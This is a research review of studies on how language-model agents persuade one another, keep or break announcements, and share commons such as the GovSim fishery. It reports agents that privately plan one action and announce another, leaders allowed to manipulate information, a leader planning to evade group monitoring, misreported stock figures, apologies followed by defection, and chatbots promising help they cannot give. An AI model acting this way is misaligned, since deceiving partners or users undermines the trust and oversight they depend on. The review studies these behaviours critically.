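An agent in a repeated dilemma may cooperate because it expects something in return, which complicates most of these comparisons. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) included games played only once. In a single prisoner's dilemma between two agents with selfish personas, plain language increased cooperation for GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 2 percent of the time when they could use plain language, but 53 percent when they could exchange only lists of numbers. DeepSeek-V3 also cooperated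 less with language than with numbers.

Language could even reduce cooperation in a stag hunt. When one DeepSeek agent had a cooperative persona and the other a selfish one, they hunted stag 37 percent of the time with language and more than 81 percent in every other condition, including silence. If only the selfish agent had switched to hares, the rate would have been 50 percent, so the cooperative agent must sometimes have hunted hares too. In this version, a hare hunter earns more if its partner hunts stag, so it has a reason to mislead its partner, unlike in the one-word game.

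The one-word result may carry over to an agreement not to empty the lake, which also leaves each agent better off if the others keep to it. It applies much less well to an agent's decision to take 20 tons instead of 10, because an agent in the fishery can gain from a small breach even when everyone else has been honest, while an agent in the one-word game that breaks its promise when the others keep theirs gets 3 points instead of 10.

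## What agents say when they try to persuade each other

Agents sharing a fishery choose their own words, whereas in the simple games the experimenters decided what kind of message agents could send. Researchers who classified the fishery conversations by type of argument found that agents mostly propose quotas, agree with one another and give reasons for restraint. No study in this group shows that a particular kind of appeal changed how much anyone harvested afterwards.

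### Eight kinds of utterance

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo assign every utterance in the GovSim chats to one of eight categories, which they grouped under three headings:

- Information covers sharing facts, identifying problems and proposing solutions.
- Negotiation covers persuasion, seeking consensus and expressing disagreement.
- Relational talk covers excusing one's own behaviour and punishing others.

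In the paper's analysis, 54 percent of utterances are negotiation, 45 percent are information and 1 percent are relational talk. Its introduction gives 62 percent for negotiation, which matches the average of the twelve figures below. The 54 percent figure may come from pooling all the utterances, which gives more weight to groups that talked more.

| Share of negotiation | Fishery | Pasture | River |
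|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen-110B | 66% | 20% | 30% |

These figures do not measure persuasion. An agent that says "I agree, let's keep to 10 tons" is seeking consensus, but the other agents may have already intended to take 10. Piatti and colleagues do not publish a separate figure for persuasion, so finding its share would require counting that label alone in the data.

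Information and negotiation are also hard to separate. Proposing a quota counts as information, and getting the others to accept it counts as negotiation. Agents often do both in one turn, but the classifier had to give each turn a single label.

The 1 percent for excuses and punishment probably leaves out complaints about another agent's catch, which would count as identifying a problem or expressing disagreement, so criticism may have been more common than that. Piatti and colleagues define punishment as imposing consequences, and GovSim's agents have none to impose. They also observe that an agent that has caught more than the others usually avoids the subject, which may be why excuses are rare.

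### A proposal and a rebuke

In one conversation that Piatti and colleagues print, the five agents had just caught 49 tons from a full lake. John pointed out that the lake would only just recover to 100 tons, and that one larger catch could start a decline. He suggested a collective limit. Kate agreed and proposed 40 tons for the whole group, arguing that this would leave more fish to reproduce and make incomes more stable.

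Kate's argument is partly wrong. The 51 tons left in the lake were already enough to refill it, so a limit of 40 tons gives up 10 tons a month without adding any fish to the next month's stock. The lower limit does provide a safety margin, because one agent could take 10 tons too many without reducing that stock. This would have answered John's worry, but Kate didn't give it as her reason. Piatti and colleagues note that some models, including GPT-4-turbo, tend to argue for limits lower than necessary.

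The second conversation involves a newcomer, Luke, whose persona prompt told him to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. He had taken 40 of the 80 tons caught that month. John named him, said he was worried about the lake and asked him to consider changing his approach. Luke admitted he had been aggressive and had not fully considered the effect on the group. He said he was open to a more balanced plan and suggested a meeting to discuss one.

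In his reply, Luke offers an excuse, makes a proposal and tries to reach consensus, which fall under three different headings. He gives no figure for his next catch. The label "consensus seeking" would describe the reply's tone correctly but would not show that he hadn't committed himself to anything.

### How leaders argue

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the fishery in which a leader publishes a policy, reports the month's catches and opens the discussion. Eight agents fish for up to six months, and the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. Groups with elected leaders lasted longer on average than groups without leaders, but the analysis of speech covers only leaders whom the experimenters appointed.

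Each leader's persona prompt gave it one of four characters. The altruistic character would sacrifice its own catch for others, and the prosocial one wanted everybody to do well. The individualistic character cared only about its own catch, while the competitive one also wanted to beat the others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the leaders' statements as appeals to logic, emotion or the speaker's character, the three means of persuasion in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. It also scored how cooperative the leaders sounded. The table gives the results for leaders running on GPT-4o. The first number in each cell is for leaders told to be honest and explain their reasoning, and the second is for leaders told they could conceal their reasoning or manipulate information.

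| Leader | Logic | Emotion | Character | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.74 → 0.64 |
| Prosocial | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| Individualistic | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| Competitive | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.36 → 0.36 |

Honest competitive leaders used logic in 70% of cases and emotion in 10%. The two public-spirited types used emotion about twice as often. Faulkner and colleagues call the competitive style "cold-rationality" and suggest that it serves to justify larger catches.

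The contrast is less stable than that suggests. Once leaders could mislead, prosocial ones used emotion less often than competitive ones, 0.08 against 0.15.

Timing may also explain part of the difference. Groups with a fixed competitive leader almost always emptied the lake in the first month, so nearly everything these leaders said in discussion came after the fish were gone. Prosocial leaders usually had five or six months of discussions while the lake still had fish. Either kind of leader may argue differently when explaining a collapse than when renewing a quota.

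### How cooperative the leaders sounded

Permission to deceive barely changed the cooperation index for three of the four leader types. Only altruistic leaders sounded clearly less cooperative, with their index falling from 0.74 to 0.64. Faulkner and colleagues suggest that most leaders keep up a "cooperative mask" whether or not they intend to deceive. This doesn't fit the competitive and individualistic leaders, who sounded uncooperative under both instructions.

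Some leaders concealed little, though they were allowed to hide their plans. One individualistic leader published an agenda in which it proposed strict monitoring for everyone and said it would look for ways to evade the checks itself. In a sample election, a voter cited this kind of plan as a reason to choose someone else.

The index is the share of utterances that the judge put in five of fifteen categories: cooperative arguments, moral considerations, social norms, concern for reputation and "psychological factors". The last includes frustration and distrust, so an agent that angrily refuses to trust its neighbours could score as cooperative. One of the best arguments for restraint in GovSim, that a lower quota will raise everyone's income, could fall under "payoff maximization", which does not count as cooperative. Leaders who speak emotionally score higher partly because of how the index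 defines cooperation.

Faulkner and colleagues measured influence separately, by counting how often agents mentioned another agent by name or chose it to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates often received no votes, but the difference between their score of 63 and the prosocial candidates' 83 was not statistically significant. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that losing candidates still influence the discussion. But the score also counts mentions that are critical. When a prosocial leader complained that Jack and Noah had caught 75 tons between them, the complaint raised both agents' scores.

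### Talking a quota up

In a longer conversation from Faulkner and colleagues, agents persuade their leader to raise a limit. Julia, an altruistic leader, proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, who had caught 20 tons the month before, said that this would badly hurt his income and asked for 6. Emma, Luke, Noah and Olivia supported him one after another, in nearly the same words. Julia offered 5 tons, but Jack and Emma still wanted 6, and she settled on 5.5, which Luke called a fair compromise.

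The final quota was 34 percent above Julia's first figure, or about 11 tons more a month across the eight agents. Nobody calculated how many fish either quota would leave in the lake. The speakers all supported sustainability and promised to watch the stock, so counting cooperative phrases would make the discussion look very successful. Whether the increase did any damage depends on how many fish there were and how fast the stock grew that month.

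Four agents agreed with Jack, but this is also weak evidence that his argument persuaded them. All of them ran on GPT-4o and had read the same conversation, and they may have been repeating the previous speaker's language. Noah copied several of Luke's sentences word for word.

It can be just as hard to tell whether a false statement is meant to persuade. One competitive leader reported that 56 tons remained after a month in which the agents had tried to catch 144 tons from a lake of 100. It had doubled the stock before subtracting the catches, although the fish reproduce only after the harvest. Faulkner and colleagues interpret the report as a deliberate attempt to reassure the group. However, the leader reported all eight catches correctly, including the largest, 50 tons. An agent trying to hide overfishing would have had good reason to change those figures, so an arithmetic mistake is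 at least as plausible.

### What models say when told to persuade

Other studies explicitly ask models to change somebody's mind. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), one model tried to move another towards a claim taken from debates and similar sources. The second model gave its opinion on a seven-point scale before and after. A third model identified the three main strategies in each message. Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common for both small and large persuaders. Cheng and You conclude that models rely mainly on giving information.

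*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election on a social network with two candidates and 16 voters, all language models. Over 11 runs, they wrote about 43,000 posts and comments. Another model checked each message for 25 persuasion techniques that the agents had not been told about, and found about 125,000 instances, or nearly three per message. Appeals to credibility, emotion and logic were the most common, followed by vagueness and distraction.

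With that many labels per message, most techniques were likely to turn up. Each model's total also depends heavily on how much it posted. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the most persuasion labels, but Bao warns that this reflects its activity more than a greater tendency to persuade.

In some runs, the voters themselves began asking candidates to put their promises in writing, with the slogan "no ink, no vote", and this demand eventually dominated the conversation. Nothing in the simulation would have enforced a signed promise, so it was no more binding than a spoken one. But the demand suggests that agents can treat a vague assurance as inadequate and press for something specific. In the printed conversation about Luke's 40-ton catch, nobody pressed him this way.

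Reasoning and appeals to credibility or character are common under all three classifications of persuasion, but the results cannot be compared closely because their categories differ. Cheng and You could count the sentence "the lake can replace only 50 tons a month" as evidence, Faulkner and colleagues as logic, and Piatti and colleagues as information rather than negotiation.

### The speaker and the listener

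How far a message moves an opinion depends a great deal on which model receives it. Cheng and You found that one message from DeepSeek-R1, their strongest persuader, moved Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. A much smaller Llama model with no special training moved Mistral by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

Longer conversations gave the persuader more influence. Over three rounds, the average effect varied by up to 1.04 points between persuaders when Llama-3.1-8B was the listener, and by up to 0.75 points between listeners when DeepSeek-R1 was the persuader. Cheng and You tested seven persuaders and only three listeners, so the ranges are not strictly comparable, but they are no reason to ignore the persuader.

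*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain et al., 2026) reports a tournament designed to separate the two effects. One agent held $100, and another had up to ten turns to ask for money for a cause. The holder's instructions were to keep as much as possible, though it could give if that seemed reasonable. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another in 1,049 games.

Which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in how much changed hands, and which agent asked for it explained 2 percent. Some of this gap came from three holders that gave away almost nothing and two agents that Sadab and colleagues had trained on persuasive dialogues, which gave away a lot. Without those five, the figures were 22 percent for the holder and 4 percent for the requester.

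In half of the games, the requester asked on behalf of one identifiable person, and in the other half on behalf of a group in a crisis. This changed the messages a great deal. Requesters named a protagonist in 80 percent of turns when asking for one person and in 44 percent when asking for a group. Holders gave away 19.8 percent of the money when the appeal was for one person and 22.0 percent when it was for a group, and the data rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

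That is good evidence against one well-known device in charitable fundraising, but wording may still matter. Messages that explicitly asked for an amount, expressed gratitude or conveyed urgency were still associated with different outcomes after Sadab and colleagues accounted for who was playing. Part of that association reflects the effect of outcomes on messages, because games in which the holder gives something last longer and contain more requests.

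A holder's first reply better predicted how much it would give away. Agents that more often refused the opening request tended to give away less in total (a rank correlation of −0.73). Holders went on to give away everything in 4 percent of games when their first gift was $5 or less, and in 95 percent when it was more than $50.

When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on successful requests, the share of the money it got from a range of holders rose from 44 to 68 percent. Training the same model on refusals cut its losses as a holder from 95 percent to 1 percent. The model trained on requests still got only 2 percent from the model trained on refusals.

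Arguments could be more effective in a fishery than in this game. The holder loses any dollar it gives away, but an agent that accepts a lower quota may catch more over the year if the others accept it too. A fisherman who explains this is offering useful information as well as asking for a favour. The instruction to keep the money may also have increased the holder's influence, because models differ in how strictly they follow instructions.

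GovSim's agents are usually copies of one model, so separating the speaker's effect from the listener's would require having different models share a lake and rotating which one proposes the quota.

### Whether model judges can be trusted

All of these studies used a language model to classify speech, and they checked it in different ways. Piatti and colleagues had one of the paper's authors label 100 random utterances, and the labels matched GPT-4-turbo's 72 percent of the time. With so few utterances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 81 percent. Agreement on the three broad headings must be at least as high, because an utterance counts as negotiation whether it is labeled persuasion or consensus seeking. Confusion between those two labels would make a separate figure for persuasion less reliable than one for negotiation as a whole.

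A judge with that error rate cannot reliably measure rare kinds of speech. If it wrongly labelled one utterance in a hundred as an excuse, those errors could account for the entire 1 percent labelled as relational talk. The classification prompt also included only the utterance, without the catches or the earlier conversation, so the judge's labels could not reflect whether a speaker who called its catch "modest" had taken 8 tons or 40.

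Faulkner and colleagues compared their judge with three other models on 880 utterances. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was high at 0.85 for cooperative speech and 0.83 for persuasion, where 1 is perfect. The models therefore apply the categories in similar ways, but they could all share the same mistake. Bao reports no comparison with human labels. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the listening model had changed its opinion reasonably, but these people did not check the strategy labels.

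Sadab and colleagues provide the most useful check, because two people labelled both amounts and categories. On 60 randomly chosen turns, the judge's figure for the money promised was off by $0.22 on average, while the two people differed by $0.10. The judge and a person agreed poorly on the type of transaction (kappa 0.25). That kappa comes from a sample with many deliberately difficult cases, so it understates ordinary performance. Still, the judge often labelled a turn as a donation when the holder had expressed an intention to give but committed no money.

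The same confusion would matter in a fishery, where "I'm open to a more balanced strategy" and "I will take 8 tons" can both sound like agreement. A model judge is probably reliable enough to extract the quota from the second statement, but people who can see the whole conversation need to check its opinion on whether the agent making the first statement was persuading, excusing itself or stalling.

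### From an appeal to a harvest

None of these studies compared catches in a shared fishery with and without an appeal, so they don't show that appeals work there. Piatti and colleagues report that greedy newcomers like Luke sometimes reduced their catches, and attribute this to discussion with the other agents. But the 80-ton harvest left only 20 tons of fish in the lake, and the stock then recovered to 40 tons. Luke could not have caught 40 tons again without taking every fish, so his next catch might well have fallen without any conversation.

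Their figures allow a rough comparison between groups. Across the twelve combinations of model and setting, chat reduced overuse more when negotiation made up more of the talk, with a correlation of about 0.74. Most of that correlation comes from Qwen-110B, which negotiated little in the pasture and river settings and gained nothing from talking there. Without Qwen, the correlation across the remaining nine combinations is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation could also arise because better models both negotiate more and use the resource more carefully.

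The leadership study cannot settle the question either, because the persona prompt that made a leader sound competitive also told it to maximize its own catch. The prompt therefore influenced both the leader's arguments and its group's harvest. Julia's conversation shows that pressure can change a quota, but the printed excerpt ends before the agents fish, so it doesn't show how much they caught.

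Researchers could test this directly by applying Lorè and colleagues' replay method just before a harvest. In different versions of the last message, the speaker might explain how many fish will grow back, appeal to the village's future, or stress its own record of restraint. The speaker would ask for the same quota in all three versions, at about the same length, and a filler message would serve as a control.

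Such a test would need many more observations than the usual GovSim experiment. With five runs of each version, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more, while Sadab and colleagues needed about a thousand games to rule out effects above 0.2. Replaying one decision takes much less computation than simulating a whole year of fishing, so samples that large should be feasible. But the test would measure only the next catch, and an appeal that works once might lose its effect when the agent hears it every month.

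## Whether agents do what they announced

An agent can agree to a quota and then exceed it, so checking whether it complied requires a record of its next catch as well as the transcript. Several studies from 2026 record both what agents announce and what they then do. Language models often depart from their announcements, though how often depends heavily on the game, and some breaches leave the group better off.

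### Announcements that researchers assign

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games, each played once, in groups of three, four and five. One game is a fishing commons. The others involve volunteering for a burdensome task, splitting a restaurant bill, going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group turn up, paying into a common fund, and working on a project whose reward depends on whoever works least.

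Each model played alone, with the other players only described to it. It read the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made, and the others' announcements, then chose its action in private. Its instructions were to maximize its own payout, and there was no penalty for breaking the announcement. Shi and colleagues gave each model each situation five times and used its most common answer.

In the commons game, each fisherman takes between 0 and 5 fish. If the group averages more than three fish per person, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing. Otherwise they all keep what they caught.

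Shi and colleagues sort breaches into four kinds by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done what it announced. They assume that the other agents do what they announced.

| Kind of breach | The agent | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Is no worse off |
| Selfish | Gains | Is worse off |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Is better off |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Is no better off |

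Suppose there are three fishermen, so the lake can sustain a total catch of 9 fish. The agent has announced a catch of 2, and the other two have announced 4 each.

| The agent takes | Total catch | Lake | The agent gets | Kind of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Survives | 0 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | Survives | 1 | Win-win |
| 2, as announced | 10 | Collapses | 0 | None |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | Collapses | 0 | Sabotaging |

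Here the agent can save the lake only by breaking its promise. Catches of 3 or more count as sabotage under the definition, although they make no difference to anyone. Shi and colleagues leave them out of their discussion of this example, but their published rates for the four kinds add up to the total only if such cases are included.

A win-win breach can also be greedy. If an agent has announced that it will take 0 fish and the other two have announced a total of 4, it can take 5 without destroying the lake, although an equal share is 3. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent did this and pointed out that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

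Selfish breaches should be impossible in this game, because an agent that destroys the lake gets nothing itself. The game therefore lacks the main temptation of a renewable fishery, a small breach that benefits the agent committing it. However, the results for groups of four list a few selfish breaches.

### How often the models broke them

Across all games and models, the agents broke 56.6 percent of their announcements, and group size made little difference. They took 72.9 percent of the opportunities to break an announcement in a way that benefited both themselves and the group, and 38.4 percent of the opportunities to gain by breaking one at the group's expense.

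These rates are easier to judge against an agent that ignores its announcement. Each possible announcement seems to have come up equally often, so such an agent would break its announcement half the time in a game with two actions and five times in six in a game with six. With three games of each type, the average is 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly that, as one would expect if the announcement had no influence on its choice, so a preference for breaking promises isn't needed to explain it.

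In the commons game, which has six possible catches, the average was about 68 percent, compared with 83 percent for an agent that ignores its announcement. The table averages the results over the three group sizes.

| Model | Broke its announcement | Win-win breaches | Sabotaging breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 81% | 56% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 57% | 16% |
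| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 51% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40% | 8% | 27% |

The paper's subtitle attributes promise-breaking to self-interest, which fits the GPT-5 models in this game. But more than four fifths of DeepSeek's breaches brought it no gain. Some of these did no harm because the lake would have collapsed anyway. In others, agents took too much and destroyed a lake that would have survived if they had kept their word.

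### What the reasoning mentions

The models also gave brief reasons for their choices, and GPT-5.1 rated how fully each explanation acknowledged the breach. In 50 percent of 20,428 breaches, the explanation did not mention the announcement. In another 4 percent, it mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge that the model had departed from it.

Agents did not mention the announcement in a narrow majority of breaches, and that majority depends on two small models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did not mention it in 82 percent of their breaches, compared with 38 percent for the other seven models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises without verbalizing awareness of it, but only four of the nine models left most of their breaches unacknowledged.

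An explanation may omit the announcement only because the prompt asked for brief reasoning. The explanations can also be unreliable. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote that it had announced 0 fish "to encourage others to catch more", but the researchers had chosen that announcement for it. A Qwen3-30B agent argued that it should keep its promise and catch nothing, but its recorded catch was 5 fish.

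The experiment's main limitation is that no model wrote its own announcement. Assigning the announcements ensured that every model faced the same situations, and Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model has less reason to keep a promise it didn't make, and these models had no chance to choose promises they could keep.

### Announcements that agents write themselves

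Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used the same six games but let groups of five agents play for ten rounds and write their own announcements. In each round:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will say.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each can read the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.
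4. The agents see what everybody did and rate how far they trust one another.

A breach counts as planned if the agent's private plan already differed from what it then announced. The table shows results from 20 commons games per model, with all five agents in each game running on the same model.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements broken | 74% | 54% | 10% |
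| Share of breaches that were planned | 54% | 89% | 28% |
| Broken in the first round | 86% | 95% | 31% |
| Broken in the last round | 71% | 41% | 7% |
| Average fish per agent per round | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The lake could supply each agent with 3 fish per round. No agent would have gained by breaking an agreement to take that amount, because taking a fourth fish would have destroyed the lake and left that agent with nothing. The GPT-5.2 and Claude agents nevertheless did not follow most of their announcements, and the Claude agents earned nothing in the first round. The Llama agents mostly did what they announced and earned almost twice as much as the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents, though they left about a third of the available fish in the lake.

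None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke between 15 and 97 percent of its announcements, Llama between 10 and 99 percent, and Claude between 0 and 62 percent. Across all six games, the three models had planned about 79 percent of their breaches, and more than 90 percent where breaches were most common. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned less than 5 percent of its breaches and seems to have mostly reacted to what the others announced.

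The design may have encouraged planned breaches. The first prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two can differ. Before the final choice, the program also showed each agent its private plan again, including any deception it had written down.

Agents sometimes helped the group by breaking their promises. In the restaurant game, each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone is better off if all order the cheap one. Llama agents broke 98 percent of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the 3 points that full cooperation yields.

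Agents that kept their promises did not always cooperate either. In the same game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 percent in the second. By then they had mostly stopped promising to order anything but the expensive dish, and their earnings stayed at about 2 points, the amount each agent gets when everybody orders it. Broken promises could likewise become less common in a fishery without any fall in overuse.

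### Whether models agree that announcements bind

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. They conclude that Llama loses because it treats announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. In the restaurant game, one Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 points a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each.

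Misplaced trust does not explain Llama's losses well. These payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time. The GPT agents broke 79 percent of their announcements in these groups, so they mostly promised to order the cheap dish. The Claude agents broke only 14 percent, so they mostly told Llama truthfully that they would order the expensive one. Yet Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half of its rounds with Claude and a third of those with GPT, and it lost more to Claude, whose agents were more honest with it.

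In the commons game, when a lone Claude agent played with four Llama agents and announced first, it broke 77 percent of its announcements, while they broke 11 percent of theirs. Claude earned 3.6 fish a round, and each Llama agent earned 2.1. But Llama agents earned the same amount when they played only with one another, so Claude was mainly taking fish that they would have left in the lake.

### False declarations in a sustainability game

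In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns. Armies and polluting industry used up a shared biosphere, and everybody lost if it ran out. The agents believed they could restore it through green industry, but the researchers had blocked this. In some versions, agents also declared whether they would attack a neighbour next turn, and which one.

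Even when the instructions did not permit lying, 44 percent of declarations were false, and the rate was 65 percent when they explicitly permitted it. Most false declarations were bluffs, where an agent threatened an attack but did not carry it out, or diversions, where it attacked a different neighbour from the one it had threatened. Permission doubled diversions from 17 to 34 percent of declarations. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4 to 2 percent.

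In these figures, any mismatch between a declaration and the next turn's action counts as a lie, even if the agent changed its mind. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has the larger army, so an agent might sensibly call one off after its neighbour armed itself. The low figure for broken promises of peace is a share of all declarations, so if agents rarely promised peace, they could have broken a larger share of those promises.

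Declarations still seemed to help preserve the biosphere, which ran out in 40 percent of runs without them and 7 percent with them. But attacks rose slightly, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent, so the biosphere may have lasted partly because fewer agents were left to use it. When agents were shown how truthful their neighbours had been, the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same, but the biosphere never ran out.

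The declarations show that a shared resource can survive frequent false statements. They were about attacks, however, so they are not evidence of whether agents would keep a promise to use less of the biosphere.

### Apologies and what follows them

After a breach, an agent can apologize and promise to do better. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep that promise in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize, read the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

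The table shows how often each agent cooperated after the first had apologized for defecting.

| Model | Apologizer, after cheating a cooperative partner | Its partner | Apologizer, after both defected | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

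GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing, but Mistral defected again after about half of its apologies. When both agents had defected and Mistral did not apologize, it cooperated in 94 percent of cases, so an apology from Mistral was a sign that it was less likely to cooperate. Mistral also apologized after its partner had cheated it. In all 30 such trials without information about earlier rounds, both agents apologized and then both defected.

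With Gemini, a cheated partner often defected once while the apologizer cooperated. This resembles the penance Farrell and Maskin proposed for a player who cheats. The experiment ended after that one choice, so it does not show whether the two would have gone back to cooperating.

Some apparent breaches may have been misunderstandings. One Claude agent proposed that both agents choose option B, which meant cooperating, and then chose A. Its partner had simultaneously proposed that both choose A and then chose B, so each agent picked the option the other had suggested. Another Claude agent called option A cooperation and proposed that both choose it. Both did, so the agent did what it had announced, although choosing A counted as defection under the rules of the game.

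In a second experiment, an apologizing agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. After cheating a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 cases and Gemini in 8 of 30, and each time the agent and its partner both cooperated afterward. Mistral took on points in all 30 cases, but it and its partner both cooperated afterward in only one. Claude took on points in 14 cases and only apologized in the other 16. It and its partner both cooperated afterward in 3 of the 14 and 9 of the 16.

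The models themselves chose when to apologize and pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues do not claim that apologizing or paying caused the later behaviour. The payments were also weaker signals than real fines would be, because the points affected nothing after the next choice. In a fishery, an agent could make amends by taking less the next month, which would directly help restore the stock.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

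An agent may also fail to keep a promise because it cannot. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied chatbots that promise users things like "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. They start from the philosopher John Searle's view that a promise presupposes the ability to carry it out. Whether such a promise is empty depends on the tools the agent has when it makes the promise, so researchers can check it right away.

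Four small open models received 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help, but had no tools to provide it. In 45.9 percent of replies, they promised help they could not give or claimed to have already given it. A check against human labels suggests the true rate was at least 31.5 percent. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4 percent, although it also judged the replies.

Telling the small models what they could not do cut their failure rate to 25 percent. When they had a scheduling tool, the same kind of information made no difference. Some still promised a reminder without using the tool to set it.

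These promises were to users, but agents that share a resource could make the same mistakes. An agent in GovSim that agrees to catch 10 tons but doesn't write the quota in its notes may take more next month without deciding to break its word. It also cannot guarantee that "we will all take 10 tons", because it controls only its own catch. Comparing agents' promises with their notes as well as their catches would help distinguish forgetting from defecting.

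### Whether to call it lying

In both of their studies, Shi and colleagues treat any mismatch between announcement and action as deception. This definition lets anyone check for deception without guessing what goes on inside a model. It also captures what matters to the other agents. If four agents limit their catch because the fifth promised to do the same, they lose the same amount of fish whether it planned to cheat, changed its mind or forgot.

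In ordinary usage, though, a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, usually made to mislead. Someone who promises sincerely and later changes their mind has broken a promise but has not lied. By that standard, the one-shot experiment did not test lying, because the models made no statements to anyone. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the breaches to "unreflective payoff optimization" rather than deliberate deception. Ufeoshi and colleagues also decline to infer deceit from an apology followed by defection.

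The word is better justified in the repeated games, because the agents wrote down what they would do before announcing something else. The written plan was part of the prompt for both the announcement and the action, so it could influence them whether or not it resembled a human intention. Shi and colleagues call the plans self-reported and acknowledge that this generated text may not reflect what determines the model's choice.

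"Promise-breaking" is the safer term when all we know is that an agent's action didn't match its announcement, and "lying" is reasonable when the agent recorded a different plan before it spoke. The choice of term affects which model looks worse. In the commons game, GPT-5.2 broke 74 percent of its announcements and Claude Opus 4.6 broke 54 percent. But Claude more often planned one catch, announced another and then broke the announcement, in 48 percent of cases compared with 40 percent for GPT-5.2. A reminder of the agreed quota might help an agent that forgets its promise or changes its mind, but it would do little to stop an agent that never meant to keep its promise.

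## Groups with selfish, mismatched or more powerful members

Most GovSim groups consist of five copies of one model with identical instructions. Researchers have also tested groups in which one member is greedier, weaker or more powerful than the rest. Conversation seems to help when that member overfishes because it misjudges the lake or has not yet heard the group's limit, but conversation did not restrain a member that planned to break its promises. In the studies of rulers and of very large groups, the agents could not talk to each other.

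### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months and then added a fifth. The newcomer's persona prompt instructed it to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. It had no information about the group's earlier actions or agreements. The researchers ran this test five times in each of the three settings.

| Average over 15 runs | Ordinary groups | With the newcomer |
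|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time, in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Over-usage | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The fishery lasted the full year in all five runs, while the pasture and the river collapsed every time. Ordinary GPT-4o groups had sustained the pasture once and the river twice, so three fewer runs out of fifteen survived with the newcomer, a difference that could easily be chance. The newcomer also did not cause every collapse. At least one group must have failed before it arrived, because the ten failed runs lasted 3.9 months on average and the newcomer first harvested in month four.

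Some of the fall in equality also comes from the newcomer missing three months of harvests, rather than from greed. If every agent took 10 units in each month it was present and the resource ran out in month four, equality would be 86 percent.

In the successful case that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a large harvest in month four and smaller ones afterwards. They credit this change to the other four agents, who raised the problem in the chat and persuaded the newcomer to harvest closer to their limit. The exchange in which Luke conceded that his 40-ton catch had been too aggressive comes from this experiment.

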